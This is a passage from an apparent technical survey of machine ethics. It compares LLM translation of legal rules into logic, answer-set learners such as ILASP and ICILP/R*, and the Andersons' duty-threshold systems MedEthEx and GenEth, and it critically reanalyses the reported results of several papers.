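The long name in brackets is only a label. Nothing in the program connects it with weight or health, and a reworded claim would get an unrelated label. The program can reason only with the word `claim`, which somebody chose in advance. The parser in the dialogue monitor automates this step. Language models can handle a much wider range of sentences than the parser, and researchers have also used them to write the rules.

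Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had language models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code on handling complaints. The target language, defeasible deontic logic, has rules about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and a ranking that determines which rule prevails in a conflict. An expert translation of the same passages contains 52 rules. A generated rule counts as a full match if its conditions and its conclusion both have the same meaning as in an expert rule:

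| Model and method | Rules produced | Full matches | Share of produced rules that match | Share of expert rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |

No method found more than 69% of the expert rules. Newer models may do better, and the scores understate quality somewhat because a correct rule counts as an error if the expert left it out. Experts also disagree with each other. In an earlier experiment that Horner and colleagues describe, three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act, and only about 3% of their rules corresponded in meaning. After the coders agreed on a common set of terms, the figure rose to between 26%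 and 53%.

The choice of predicates also limited the language models. In a two-stage version, one model extracted the predicates and another wrote the rules. Changing the model that wrote the rules made little difference, so Horner and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the extraction. When they gave the models a list of predicates from earlier passages to reuse, the models often used them in the wrong places.

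Several of the errors concern exceptions. Under one clause, a company may close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One translation included the four cases in which the company may close a complaint but omitted the general rule that the complaint must stay open. Another included the general rule but added a condition for each exception, requiring that it not apply. Other translations joined conditions with "and" where the law has "or".

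The study doesn't test whether the exceptions override the general rules. The prompt doesn't ask the models to rank rules, and none of the six evaluation questions covers ranking. One example in the prompt is a confidentiality clause, translated into one rule that forbids a company to disclose personal information and another that requires disclosure when the industry ombudsman asks for it. The translation doesn't specify which rule takes priority.

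A model can also misclassify whether an exception permits, requires or forbids an action. Horner and colleagues found no confusion between obligations, permissions and prohibitions in their final experiments. In *PolicyKG* (2026), however, a small model, Mistral 7B, classified 86.9% of 443 policy rules correctly but labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. A much simpler classifier based on word counts classified 90.3% of the rules correctly. For the care robot, mistaking a permission for an obligation would turn "may disclose" in case 2 into "must disclose".

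### LOGicalThought

LOGicalThought, the system by Nananukul and colleagues that writes rules for ErgoAI, uses a language model both before and after the logical reasoning. Given a set of guidelines, a situation and a statement to check, it works as follows:

1. The language model selects the relevant passages of the guidelines.
2. It turns them into a graph of concepts, lists the facts of the situation and breaks the statement down into questions.
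3. It translates all of this into an ErgoAI program with general rules, exceptions and priorities. A script repairs the syntax, and the system discards any part that still doesn't compile.
4. ErgoAI runs the questions as queries.
5. The language model receives the graph, the program and the answers, and decides whether the statement follows, is contradicted or remains open.

Nananukul and colleagues tested LOGicalThought with six language models on contracts, US tax law, clinical trials and the rulebook of the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. They report an average improvement of 4.41% over the best of four ordinary prompting methods. The accuracies in their results table give a mean difference of 2.9 percentage points, with LOGicalThought ahead in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Its largest gains on any single benchmark were 13.2 points for "if-then" statements, 10.2 for negated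 statements and 5.5 for statements with "unless". On contracts, accuracy on "unless" statements fell by 0.8 points. The system therefore helped least with exceptions, although handling them was a main reason for choosing ErgoAI.

These scores measure the final answers, not the rules, and the programs printed in the paper contain serious errors. One rule, shown here with a shorter name, is supposed to represent a tax provision about stepfathers and stepmothers:

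```
provision(?X, ?Y) :-
    sibling_of(?Y, ?P), child_of(?X, ?P).
```

This rule describes a parent's brother or sister, so it covers uncles and aunts instead of step-parents. The exception in the same program can't work either. The general rule about Alice and Bob applies only if Bob is Charlie's sibling, which is also the condition for the exception. The priority statement refers to `exception_rule`, but no rule in the program has that label.

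In the *Dungeons & Dragons* example, the statement being tested is that a character may end her move in an ally's space unless her speed is 0. The rulebook forbids willingly ending a move in an occupied space, but the generated program contains a rule that any creature with a speed above 0 may do so. That rule makes the statement being tested a premise. All of these programs are syntactically plausible, and a compiler can't detect that a rule is about the wrong relatives.

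If language models could apply written exceptions reliably, a developer might skip the translation. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), frontier models answered all 43 scenarios in English about simple eligibility rules correctly but failed on nested "unless" clauses. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) got better results with artificial rules. They specified which of four definitions of "not" to use. The definitions give the same answers unless a program has a loop through negation, as the care robot's rules for disclosing and refusing do. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main test correctly. Three smaller open models scored between 65% and 81% even on programs without loops.

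Those open models did better when they only translated the text and a solver did the reasoning. On 44 programs, under a definition that allows a statement to be undefined, their accuracy rose from 49–62% to 74–95%. But Bao and colleagues had generated the text from logical rules, one rule at a time, so it already contained predicates for the models to copy, unlike a legal code or a resident's remark.

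### What a missing fact counts as

A translation can be correct and still incomplete. The effect of a missing fact depends on where the `not` stands in the rule, as the chatbot program and Dyoub and colleagues' insulin rule show (both with shorter names):

```
unethical(A) :- answer(A), claim(A), not certificate(A).
ethical(A)   :- answer(A), not unethical(A).

unethical(take_insulin, P, T) :-
    person(P), time(T), not not_diabetic(P, T).
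```

| Fact that is true but missing | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer makes a health claim without a certificate | ethical | The customer may be misled |
| The claim has a certificate | unethical | The customer loses accurate information |
| Dave isn't diabetic | unethical | Carla doesn't get the insulin |

The insulin rule errs on the side of caution, at least for Dave. The chatbot program errs towards approving an answer when the claim is missing, and towards disapproving it when the certificate is missing. So the program isn't permissive overall, even though its last line calls an answer ethical if it isn't known to be unethical. Hal's COVID-19 rule errs towards permission, because a resident may go to the bar if nobody recorded their positive test.

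The chatbot's original rule against incorrect information is much stricter:

```
unethical(V) :- not correct(V), answer(V).
```

This rule classifies every answer as unethical unless the program can show that the answer is correct. If a developer added it to the five health-claim cases, it would classify all five answers as unethical, because none is recorded as correct. The trainer judged only two unethical.

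What a rule assumes when a fact is missing can depend on which facts people happen to record. Hal's training data listed people who were not diabetic. Suppose Robin had instead recorded `diabetic` for the three people whose insulin Hal should leave alone, and nothing for the others. The same verdicts would then support the rule `unethical(take_insulin, P, T) :- diabetic(P, T)`, and Hal could take insulin from anyone without a medical record.

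Strong negation (the minus sign), which *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) puts into English as "explicitly false", lets a program distinguish "false" from "unknown". A developer could combine it with `not` for the insulin request:

```
unethical(P)  :- diabetic(P).
-unethical(P) :- -diabetic(P).
ask(P)        :- has_insulin(P), not diabetic(P), not -diabetic(P).
```

If Hal knows only that Dave has insulin, the program derives `ask(dave)` and gives no verdict. Once somebody records `diabetic(dave)` or `-diabetic(dave)`, the program no longer derives `ask(dave)`, and one of the other rules applies.

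The minus sign alone doesn't guarantee that a program distinguishes "unknown" from "false". The chatbot program derives `-certificate(A)` whenever no certificate is on record, so it treats "unknown" as "false". That is reasonable if the company keeps a complete register of certificates, but not if nobody has looked. Strong negation can also weaken a prohibition. Horner and colleagues' models produced one translation that listed the absence of every exception. Its rule forbids closing a complaint only if the consumer has explicitly not consented, so it wouldn't stop a company that had never asked.

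The care robot could likewise have a rule to ask whenever it can establish neither `danger` nor `-danger`. But the robot must either speak or stay silent while it waits for a reply. If a resident may have taken an overdose, a few minutes of silence could matter, so the developer still has to choose a default.

### Exceptions drafted with stakeholders

Instead of learning exceptions from verdicts, developers can ask people for them directly. SLEEC rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, and consist of a default followed by "unless" clauses. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example for a healthcare robot. When the user asks it to open the curtains, the robot should do so, unless the user is undressed, in which case it explains why it can't, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Leaving out the explanation, the rule has the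 same nested form as the ambulance exception:

```
open(X) :- asked(X), not ex(X).
ex(X)   :- undressed(X), not ex2(X).
ex2(X)  :- distressed(X).
```

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives such rules a precise logical form that developers can run with logic programming tools. Rules with several "unless" clauses need this precision. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the last clause whose condition holds. In one of its rules, a robot in a rehabilitation centre shows a resting patient the next exercise unless one of three exceptions applies. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks for their input. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

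De Sanctis and colleagues also say that the last clause takes effect only after encouragement. The two descriptions give different results for a patient who has finished every repetition and is in pain. The robot alerts the nurse if the last true clause takes precedence, but shows the next exercise if encouragement has to come first.

The process of drafting the rules is a loop:

1. The team identifies ethical principles that matter in the setting.
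2. It compares them with the robot's capabilities to find concrete concerns.
3. It drafts defaults and "unless" clauses.
4. Software checks the rules for conflicts and other faults.
5. The team resolves the faults with stakeholders. According to *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), this may mean returning to the elicitation stage.

De Sanctis and colleagues settled on nine rules for the rehabilitation robot after revising their drafts with outside experts. In an experiment reported in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, wrote rules from a description of a system's capabilities. The participants found the formal language difficult and time-consuming, partly because the first version of the tool didn't warn them when they had forgotten to define an event.

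That mistake shows an advantage of elicitation. A person can write an exception using a word the system doesn't have yet, and a tool can then report that the word needs a definition. A learner can't make the mistake, because it uses only the predicates in its mode declarations. If a developer had declared only the user's request and the time of day for the curtain robot, the learner couldn't produce the condition `undressed` from any number of verdicts. Somebody would first have to think about privacy, and the robot would then need a way to detect whether the user is dressed.

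Elicitation still relies on people to foresee the exceptions, the difficulty that led Dyoub and colleagues to learn rules from cases. It also doesn't settle what a missing fact means. The 2026 paper on norm operationalisation includes a sample rule for another assistive robot with the clause `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport`. The clause protects a person's right to refuse help, but taken by itself it would also prevent a call for someone who is unconscious, unless the robot distinguishes a refusal from silence.

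## Telling an exception from a mistaken or conflicting verdict

The examples so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, so each contrary case leads to a change in the rules. But judges make mistakes, and two careful judges can disagree. How a learner can handle an odd verdict depends on the recorded facts. Case 2 differs from case 1 in one recorded fact, `danger`, so a rule can treat the two cases differently. The learner must then decide whether the verdict justifies a longer program or is more likely a mistake. If two cases match in every recorded fact but have opposite verdicts, no exception can separate them, and any program gets at least one of them wrong.

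### The price of an exception

ILASP uses penalties to choose between a longer program and an unexplained verdict. Each example has a penalty, which is either a positive whole number or infinity. ILASP looks for the hypothesis with the lowest sum of its length and the penalties of the examples it doesn't cover. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) calls this sum the score. A hypothesis must cover every example with an infinite penalty. If the same case occurs twice in the data, a hypothesis that gets it wrong has both penalties added to its score.

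Imagine that the care robot's judge has already supplied dozens of ordinary cases, in which disclosing a private matter was wrong and repeating a harmless remark was not. Each has a penalty of 1. The judge now adds cases like case 2, where a life is in danger and disclosure is not wrong:

| Cases like case 2 | Score of `wrong :- private` | Score of `wrong :- private, not danger` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
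| 0 | 2 | 3 | no exception |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | exception |

The short rule scores 2 for its literals plus 1 for each emergency, while the rule with the exception always scores 3, and the lower score is preferred. In general, *k* contrary cases with penalty *p* each justify an exception of *c* extra literals when *k* × *p* is greater than *c*.

With a penalty of 2, a single odd verdict is therefore enough for ILASP to learn a one-literal exception, even if the verdict is a mistake. If a judge mistakenly marks an ordinary breach of confidence as not wrong, and the record mentions that the request came at night, ILASP can learn `wrong :- private, not night`, and the robot would then share secrets at night. More cases are a better safeguard than a lower penalty. If the data also contained three night-time requests with the verdict "wrong", the exception would score 3 + 3 × 2 =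 9 and the plain rule only 4.

Penalties that are too low cause the opposite problem. If all five confidentiality cases have the same penalty, the best program depends on its size:

| Penalty per case | No rules | `wrong :- private` | The six-literal programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **2** | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | **5** | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | **6** |

With a penalty of 1, ILASP would return an empty program, and the robot could repeat anything it heard. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two cases. If a program has to cover both, the best one is `a :- b`, which scores 2. If each case instead has a penalty of 1, the empty program is better because it scores only 1.

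The developer chooses these numbers, and the choice matters most for rare cases. Law and colleagues applied ILASP3 to CAVIAR, a dataset of surveillance footage, to learn when two people start and stop meeting. The group of people who were meeting changed at only 22 of about 24,500 time points. The researchers gave each of these 22 a penalty of 100, because with a penalty of 1 ILASP3 would probably have treated them as errors and learned nothing. Overdoses in a care home are also rare and could be treated as errors in the same way. Parac and colleagues, whose system learns the stages of an agent's task from unreliable sensors, also warn that valid but rare examples can get low penalties because they look like noise, so they generate extra examples from what the system has already learned.

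A penalty can express how confident the developer is in a verdict, or how bad it would be for the robot to get the case wrong. These can conflict. If a hurried judge gives a verdict about an overdose, its unreliability is a reason for a low penalty, but the risk to a life is a reason for a high one. ILASP takes a single number for both. It also weighs the penalty against added literals, so a penalty of 12 means that the developer would accept up to 12 more literals to get the case right.

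*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) derives the balance from information theory instead. Its method looks for the hypothesis that lets someone communicate the examples in the shortest message. The paper reports that this works better than an earlier description-length method, for instance when the examples are few or unbalanced. A developer no longer has to choose a penalty, but message length doesn't measure harm, so a verdict about an overdose doesn't count for more than one about a divorce unless somebody adds that information.

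FOLD treats leftover cases as noise only if it finds no pattern in them. In an example by Shakerin and colleagues, one non-flying penguin is enough for an exception, because its record contains the word `penguin`. The data also include a jet recorded only as flying, which FOLD classifies as noise. Jets do fly, so the verdict was correct but the record was incomplete. A case without a pattern may therefore be a mistake or the first sign of an exception that has no predicate yet.

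Law and colleagues also tested how well ILASP3 learns from mistaken verdicts. They gave it up to 200 small graphs, mislabelled 5%, 10% or 20% of them at random, and tested the learned programs on 1,000 new graphs. With enough examples, average accuracy was well over 90% even at the highest error rate. ILASP3's accuracy at learning preferences between journeys fell to just under 80% when 40% of the comparisons were wrong. However, random errors tend to cancel out, and moral errors can be systematic. If every judge in the home underestimates how much residents with dementia care about their privacy, the mistaken verdicts form a pattern, and ILASP will learn it as an exception.

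### Opposite verdicts on the same facts

When cases with conflicting verdicts have identical recorded facts, ILASP compares the total penalties on each side. D'Asaro shows this with FastLAS, which adds up penalties in the same way. Given two contradictory examples with penalties of 3 and 1, FastLAS learns a rule that covers the first. When D'Asaro swaps the penalties, FastLAS returns no rule.

Rule length also adds to the penalty, which gives an advantage to the verdict that needs no rule. Suppose several judges assess the same private disclosure, contradicting a verdict adds a penalty of 1, and other cases make the condition `private` necessary. The rule `wrong :- private` has a penalty of 2 for its two literals, plus 1 for each judge who said "not wrong". An empty program has a penalty of 1 for each judge who said "wrong". The prohibition therefore needs a margin of at least three votes,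 and a margin of two gives a tie. If the developer had put `permitted` in the head instead, the permission would need the extra votes.

ILED has no penalties, and it cannot learn from contradictory verdicts. Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, explain why using the example of a chatbot for teenagers' mental health. A teenager writes that they are sad and want to die. One person advises the chatbot to restrain the teenager, and another advises it to encourage them. ILED can learn a rule for each piece of advice, but the program then recommends both actions. ILED would normally narrow one of the rules by adding a condition from its support set. Here every available condition holds in both cases, so adding one changes nothing, and ILED has no operation for deleting a rule or a verdict.

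Wang and colleagues add that operation in a system called ICILP/R\*. Two learned rules conflict if the detailed kernel rules behind them have the same body. The heads must presumably be incompatible as well, though the printed proposition omits this. Otherwise "restrain the teenager" would conflict with "call a doctor". Each kernel rule's score is the number of cases that support it minus the number that conflict with it. If two people advise restraint and one advises encouragement, restraint scores 1 and encouragement scores −1.

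ICILP/R\* uses the scores at three points for each window of cases:

1. Before learning, it compares the new cases with the existing rules. If a new verdict conflicts with a rule, it deletes whichever has the lower score. If the scores are equal, the old rule stays.
2. During learning, it deletes any kernel rule from the new window whose score is below zero, along with the cases behind it.
3. After learning, it checks each new rule against the stored earlier cases, and deletes the rule if conflicts reduce its score to zero.

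Deleting a kernel rule doesn't always delete the general rule derived from it. The general rule disappears only when its support set is empty.

These thresholds have some odd effects. If ten people split 4–3–3 between three pieces of advice in one window, the scores are −2, −4 and −4, and ICILP/R\* deletes all three. That may be reasonable when the panel is divided, but the chatbot then has no advice for a teenager at risk. Because a tie keeps the old rule, the result can also depend on which verdict arrived first.

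A more serious problem arises when verdicts conflict because a fact is missing, as in cases 1 and 2 without the predicate `danger`. Ordinary secrets are more common than emergencies, so ICILP/R\* would delete the emergency verdicts as the minority view, although neither judge made a mistake. This would remove the contradiction, which was the only sign that the vocabulary lacked a predicate. The Andersons' numerical systems can respond to a contradiction by adding a duty. ICILP/R\* stores the losing kernel rules with their scores, which a developer could search for disagreements that need another predicate, but Wang and colleagues don't propose this.

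Comparing kernel rules can also miss real disagreements. If the record includes the day of the week, two judges who disagree about the same kind of secret on different days have different cases, so the learner can turn their disagreement into an exception for one of those days.

### What the tests of ICILP/R\* measured

The ethical test uses the chatbot for teenagers. Wang and colleagues print four sample cases. In three of them, the teenager writes the sentence about wanting to die, and the advice is restraint twice and encouragement once. In the fourth, the teenager is only sad, and there is no advice. The system learned

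```
decision(restraint, X) :- want_to_die(X), input(X).
```

The fourth case explains why the rule mentions wanting to die and not just sadness. Wang and colleagues consider the rule ethical because it agrees with the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to allow harm through inaction. But Asimov's law plays no part in the learning. Restraint won by two votes to one, and with the labels swapped the same algorithm would have learned to encourage the teenager. (The paper gives the final scores as 2 and 1, which are plain counts of the advice on each side. Its own formula gives 1 and −1, with the same winner.)

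The larger test used 1,000 examples from CAVIAR, which have no moral content. Wang and colleagues replaced a small share of the labels with others, such as "fighting" or "moving". They trained on the first 90% of the examples and tested on the rest, using five datasets for each error rate. They compared ICILP/R\* with two simpler modifications of ILED that tolerate conflicts. ILED/R discards a whole window if it conflicts with the current rules, and ILED/RV stops learning when the number of conflicts reaches a threshold. The table gives average macro-F1 on the test data. F1 combines the share of a program's detections that are correct with the share of true instances it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes, so a class with one example counts as much as a class with hundreds.

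| Intended share of altered labels | Actual number per dataset | ILED/R | ILED/RV | ICILP/R\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.933 |
| 0.2% | 5.2 | 0.583 | 0.550 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 10.4 | 0.490 | 0.439 | 0.664 |

ICILP/R\* has the highest average at every error rate. (The 0.439 seems to be the training average in the wrong column, since the five test scores average 0.527. That is still below 0.664.) Deleting the weaker side of a conflict therefore seems better than discarding ten cases at a time or giving up.

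The drop from 0.933 to 0.664 is harder to interpret. Two of the five datasets in the first row contain no altered labels, and the datasets in the second row contain more than twice as many as intended. The test data also come from the altered datasets, so a program can lose points for failing to reproduce a wrong label. With only 100 test examples, one mislabelled example can be the only member of its class. Most of the scores for ICILP/R\* are 1.000, about 0.665 or 0.497, as expected if a program gets the common classes right and misses a rare one completely. Some of the drop may come from errors in the test labels rather than worse rules.

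Wang and colleagues also count how many labels differ from the learned program's output. At the highest error rate, an average of 10.6 labels differ from the output of ICILP/R\*, close to the 10.4 that they altered, compared with 123.2 for ILED/R. They take the close match as a sign that the system removed the rules it had learned from wrong labels, but the labels that differ may not be the ones they altered. In one dataset with 12 altered labels, only one label differs from ICILP/R\*'s output. Unless that count is a misprint, the program reproduced at least 11 of the errors.

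In a third experiment, on the whole of CAVIAR, they compare F1 scores with other systems:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| FastLAS | 0.907 |
| ICILP/R\* | 0.85 |
| ILASP3 | 0.837 |
| OLED, which learns online without going back to past examples | 0.792 |

The scores for the other three systems come from earlier papers, but Law and colleagues actually report 0.842 for ILASP3, so ICILP/R\* is less than 0.01 ahead. Its score also excludes results from test sets with examples that Wang and colleagues considered inconsistent. In one of these examples, one person is inactive and another is walking, and at the next time point the two are meeting. Wang and colleagues argue that this is impossible, but every meeting has to start at some time point, and the task is to learn when. If the two people weren't already meeting, the example could be one of the 22 rare changes that Law and colleagues protected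 with a high penalty.

The label may still be wrong, but the researchers made that judgment by hand, about a kind of example that their learned rules could not cover. Law and colleagues tested on all the data, one tenth at a time. The third experiment therefore doesn't show that ICILP/R\* is better than ILASP3. The manual judgment also weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that their method resolves conflicts without manual intervention.

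In another test, on splitting sentences into phrases, ICILP/R\* averaged 0.748 over five tasks and an approximate learner called INSPIRE averaged 0.733. The comparison omitted ILASP3, which averaged 0.756 with 100 training examples in results Law and colleagues had already published on the same tasks. The advantage of ICILP/R\* is its ability to learn from cases as they arrive, rather than greater accuracy.

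### Whether to count verdicts

The harmful advice in the chatbot test was rejected only because it was outnumbered. It would have become the rule if a majority had been mistaken, or if one malicious person had submitted it three times, because neither ICILP/R\* nor ILASP checks who gave a verdict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They expect the learned rules to reflect what most of a population accepts, and recommend separate rule bases for regions with different ethical standards. Separate rule bases would stop one region from outvoting another, but they wouldn't protect a minority within a region or correct a mistaken local majority.

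A better defence of counting is Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent judges is more reliable than a single judge if each is right more than half the time. With three judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Law and colleagues' results with random errors are consistent with this. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and the theorem doesn't apply to judges who copy each other or share a prejudice. Counting is a sensible way to remove slips, but it can't show that a widely held view is correct.

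A developer can put some questions beyond the reach of a vote. For the chatbot, one line of background knowledge would be enough:

```
:- decision(encouragement, X), want_to_die(X).
```

In ILASP, no number of malicious verdicts with finite penalties could overturn this constraint, because a program that encouraged the teenager would have no answer set. The developer would then use Asimov's law, or at least one consequence of it, to guide the learning instead of to check the result. This seems right when the developer is more confident in a prohibition than in the judges. But somebody has to foresee the need for such a constraint and write it by hand.

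Another approach combines people's reasons instead of counting their conclusions. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, criticise majority voting for treating differing opinions as noise. They studied a Reddit forum where people judge each other's behaviour in personal conflicts. Their system turns the comments into weighted constraints and searches for the verdict most consistent with the conflicting testimony. It departed from the popular verdict 62% of the time, and the paper reports 86% agreement with independent human evaluators. The evaluators are also people giving verdicts, so their agreement doesn't prove the system right, but it suggests that a vote can be a poor summary of the reasons behind it.

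A learner can also model each judge separately. Law and colleagues used ILASP3 on a survey in which 60 people each compared ten cars in pairs. Some contradicted themselves, for example by preferring one car to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, so no set of weak constraints could fit all their answers. ILASP3 learned separate preferences for each person and correctly predicted 88% of the comparisons left out of training. When the researchers left out every comparison involving a particular car, it still correctly predicted 86.3%. A care home could likewise learn one program for each judge, let the robot act where the programs agree, and send the remaining cases to a person along with the rules supporting each verdict.

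## Exceptions compared with thresholds on duties

A rule built on the fact `danger` does not distinguish a sprained ankle from an overdose unless somebody records them under different names. The Andersons' systems avoid this by scoring each action on every relevant duty. They also use ILP, but their rules can contain only lower bounds on the differences between two actions' scores.

### MedEthEx and its four cases

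MedEthEx advises on a single kind of medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, score both actions on three duties: nonmaleficence (N), or not causing harm, beneficence (B), or improving the patient's life, and respect for autonomy (A). Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. A duty differential is the preferred action's score minus the other action's score. MedEthEx learned from four cases:

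| Case | The patient refuses | Preferred action | N | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | a life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| M2 | medicine that would ease some symptoms, because of a false rumour | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| M3 | chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, convinced that he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| M4 | simple surgery on a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

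Each case also supplies a negative example, its mirror image with every sign reversed. If accepting is preferable to trying again, then trying again isn't preferable to accepting. From the eight examples MedEthEx learned a threshold principle, under which an action is preferable if it satisfies at least one of these lines:

- A ≥ 3
- N ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- N ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
- B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

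In words, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a large benefit.

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because harm and benefit each have three levels and autonomy has two. Working through them by hand shows that the principle, learned from four verdicts, selects exactly one action in each. Most of this coverage comes from assuming that an action remains preferable if its differentials stay the same or rise, which Anderson and colleagues call a commonsense inference. With this assumption, 12 of the 14 cases outside the training set follow from a training case. In the other two, the refusal would harm the patient but forgo no benefit, and the principle's answers are guesses that no negative example contradicts.

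A simpler method would multiply each duty's score by a weight and add up the results, but no set of weights fits even the four training cases. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights. M1 requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*), and M3 requires *n* + *b* > *a*. Together they give 3*a* > 4*a*, so *a* must be negative, and respect for a patient's wishes would count against an action. But M2 requires *a* > *b* and M4 requires 2*b* > *a*, so *a* must also be positive. Lower bounds can fit the cases because they let a fully autonomous decision determine the outcome regardless of the other scores.

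### How GenEth builds a principle

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties and the range of its scores in advance. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) let an ethicist supply them during training. The ethicist describes a case, names the preferred action, and lists each action's ethically relevant features and their degrees. GenEth infers a duty from each feature. For example, if only the worse action involves harm, it infers a duty to minimise harm. An action then becomes a list of integers, one for each duty, and a case becomes a list of differentials.

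A principle has the form

*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) ← (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₘ ≥ *v*ₘ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,ₖ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₘ ≥ *v*ₘ,ₖ)

Here *p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) means that *a*₁ is ethically preferable to *a*₂, Δ*d*ᵢ is the differential for duty *i*, and each *v* is a lower bound. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Each bracket is one alternative, like a line of the MedEthEx principle.

GenEth learns the bounds as follows:

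1. It starts with one alternative and sets every bound to its lowest possible value, so that the principle accepts all cases and all their mirror images.
2. It raises the bounds until the alternative rejects every mirror image.
3. If this also rejects some of the real cases, it adds another alternative with the lowest bounds and raises those until the alternative rejects every mirror image but still accepts at least one of the remaining cases.
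4. It repeats step 3 until the principle accepts every real case.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In their first case, the driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver alone. The two possible actions differ only in autonomy, so GenEth learns "autonomy ≥ −1". In the next case, a driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. This case contradicts the principle, so GenEth replaces it with "lane-keeping ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1, or lane-keeping ≥ 1". After six cases, the principle has five alternatives. One of them lets the car stop a driver from speeding, but only if harm prevention is at least −1, so the car doesn't interfere with somebody who is rushing a passenger to hospital.

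No bounds can fit two cases that have the same scores but opposite verdicts. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, widen the range of a score or name a new feature. *GENETH*, an earlier account of the system by Anderson and Anderson, gives examples of the last two. When a patient declines a reminder to take medication, the machine should notify an overseer if the medication would make debilitating symptoms vanish, but not if it would only make the patient more comfortable. With benefit scores limited to −1 and +1, the two cases have the same scores, so the ethicist widens the range to ±2, and GenEth learns the alternative "benefit ≥ 3". In a later case, the patient doesn't respond to the reminder. The scores match those of the patient who declined a small benefit, but the machine should notify the overseer. A wider range wouldn't describe this difference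 well, so the ethicist adds a duty to maximise interaction.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists to answer 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with the system's. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing it with a person. The questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%.

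About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, and on those a consistent principle necessarily matches the verdicts of the ethicist who supplied them. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, about 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. Guessing between two actions would match about half the answers, so 85% is still a good result, though the set of questions was small and included training cases.

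Anderson and Anderson also report that on every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the system, and they see this as a consensus. The 17 disagreements fall on 11 of the 28 questions, with no more than two on any one of them, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on six questions. The Andersons hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, and by that standard some of these questions may not have been suitable for a machine.

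The test also leaves out a step that a working system would need, because the ethicists read descriptions in English, while GenEth needs duty scores that somebody has to assign. Anderson and Anderson suggest that agreement would improve if the questions pointed more clearly to the ethical features involved. That might remove misunderstandings, but it would also give the ethicists more of the project's own analysis of each case.

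### The confidentiality cases as scores

For the care robot, two duties are enough to begin with: confidentiality (C) and harm prevention (H). GenEth needs a preferred action, so disclosing now counts as better than refusing in case 2, and not merely as "not wrong". These scores are invented, like the cases:

| Case | Preferred action | Its scores (C, H) | Scores of the alternative | Differentials |
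|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: private, no danger | refuse | +1, 0 | −1, 0 | +2, 0 |
| 2: private, danger | disclose | −1, +2 | +1, −1 | −2, +3 |
| 3: private, danger, help coming | refuse | +1, 0 | −1, +1 | +2, −1 |

Raising each bound no further than necessary gives this sequence:

| Cases entered | Principle |
|---|---|
| 1 | C ≥ −1 |
| 1, 2 | C ≥ −1 and H ≥ −2, or H ≥ 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | C ≥ −1 and H ≥ −2, or H ≥ 2 |

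Case 2 adds an alternative, because disclosing is the right action in that case despite the low score for confidentiality. Case 3 raises the bound on H from 1 to 2, because its mirror image, (−2, +1), would satisfy "H ≥ 1".

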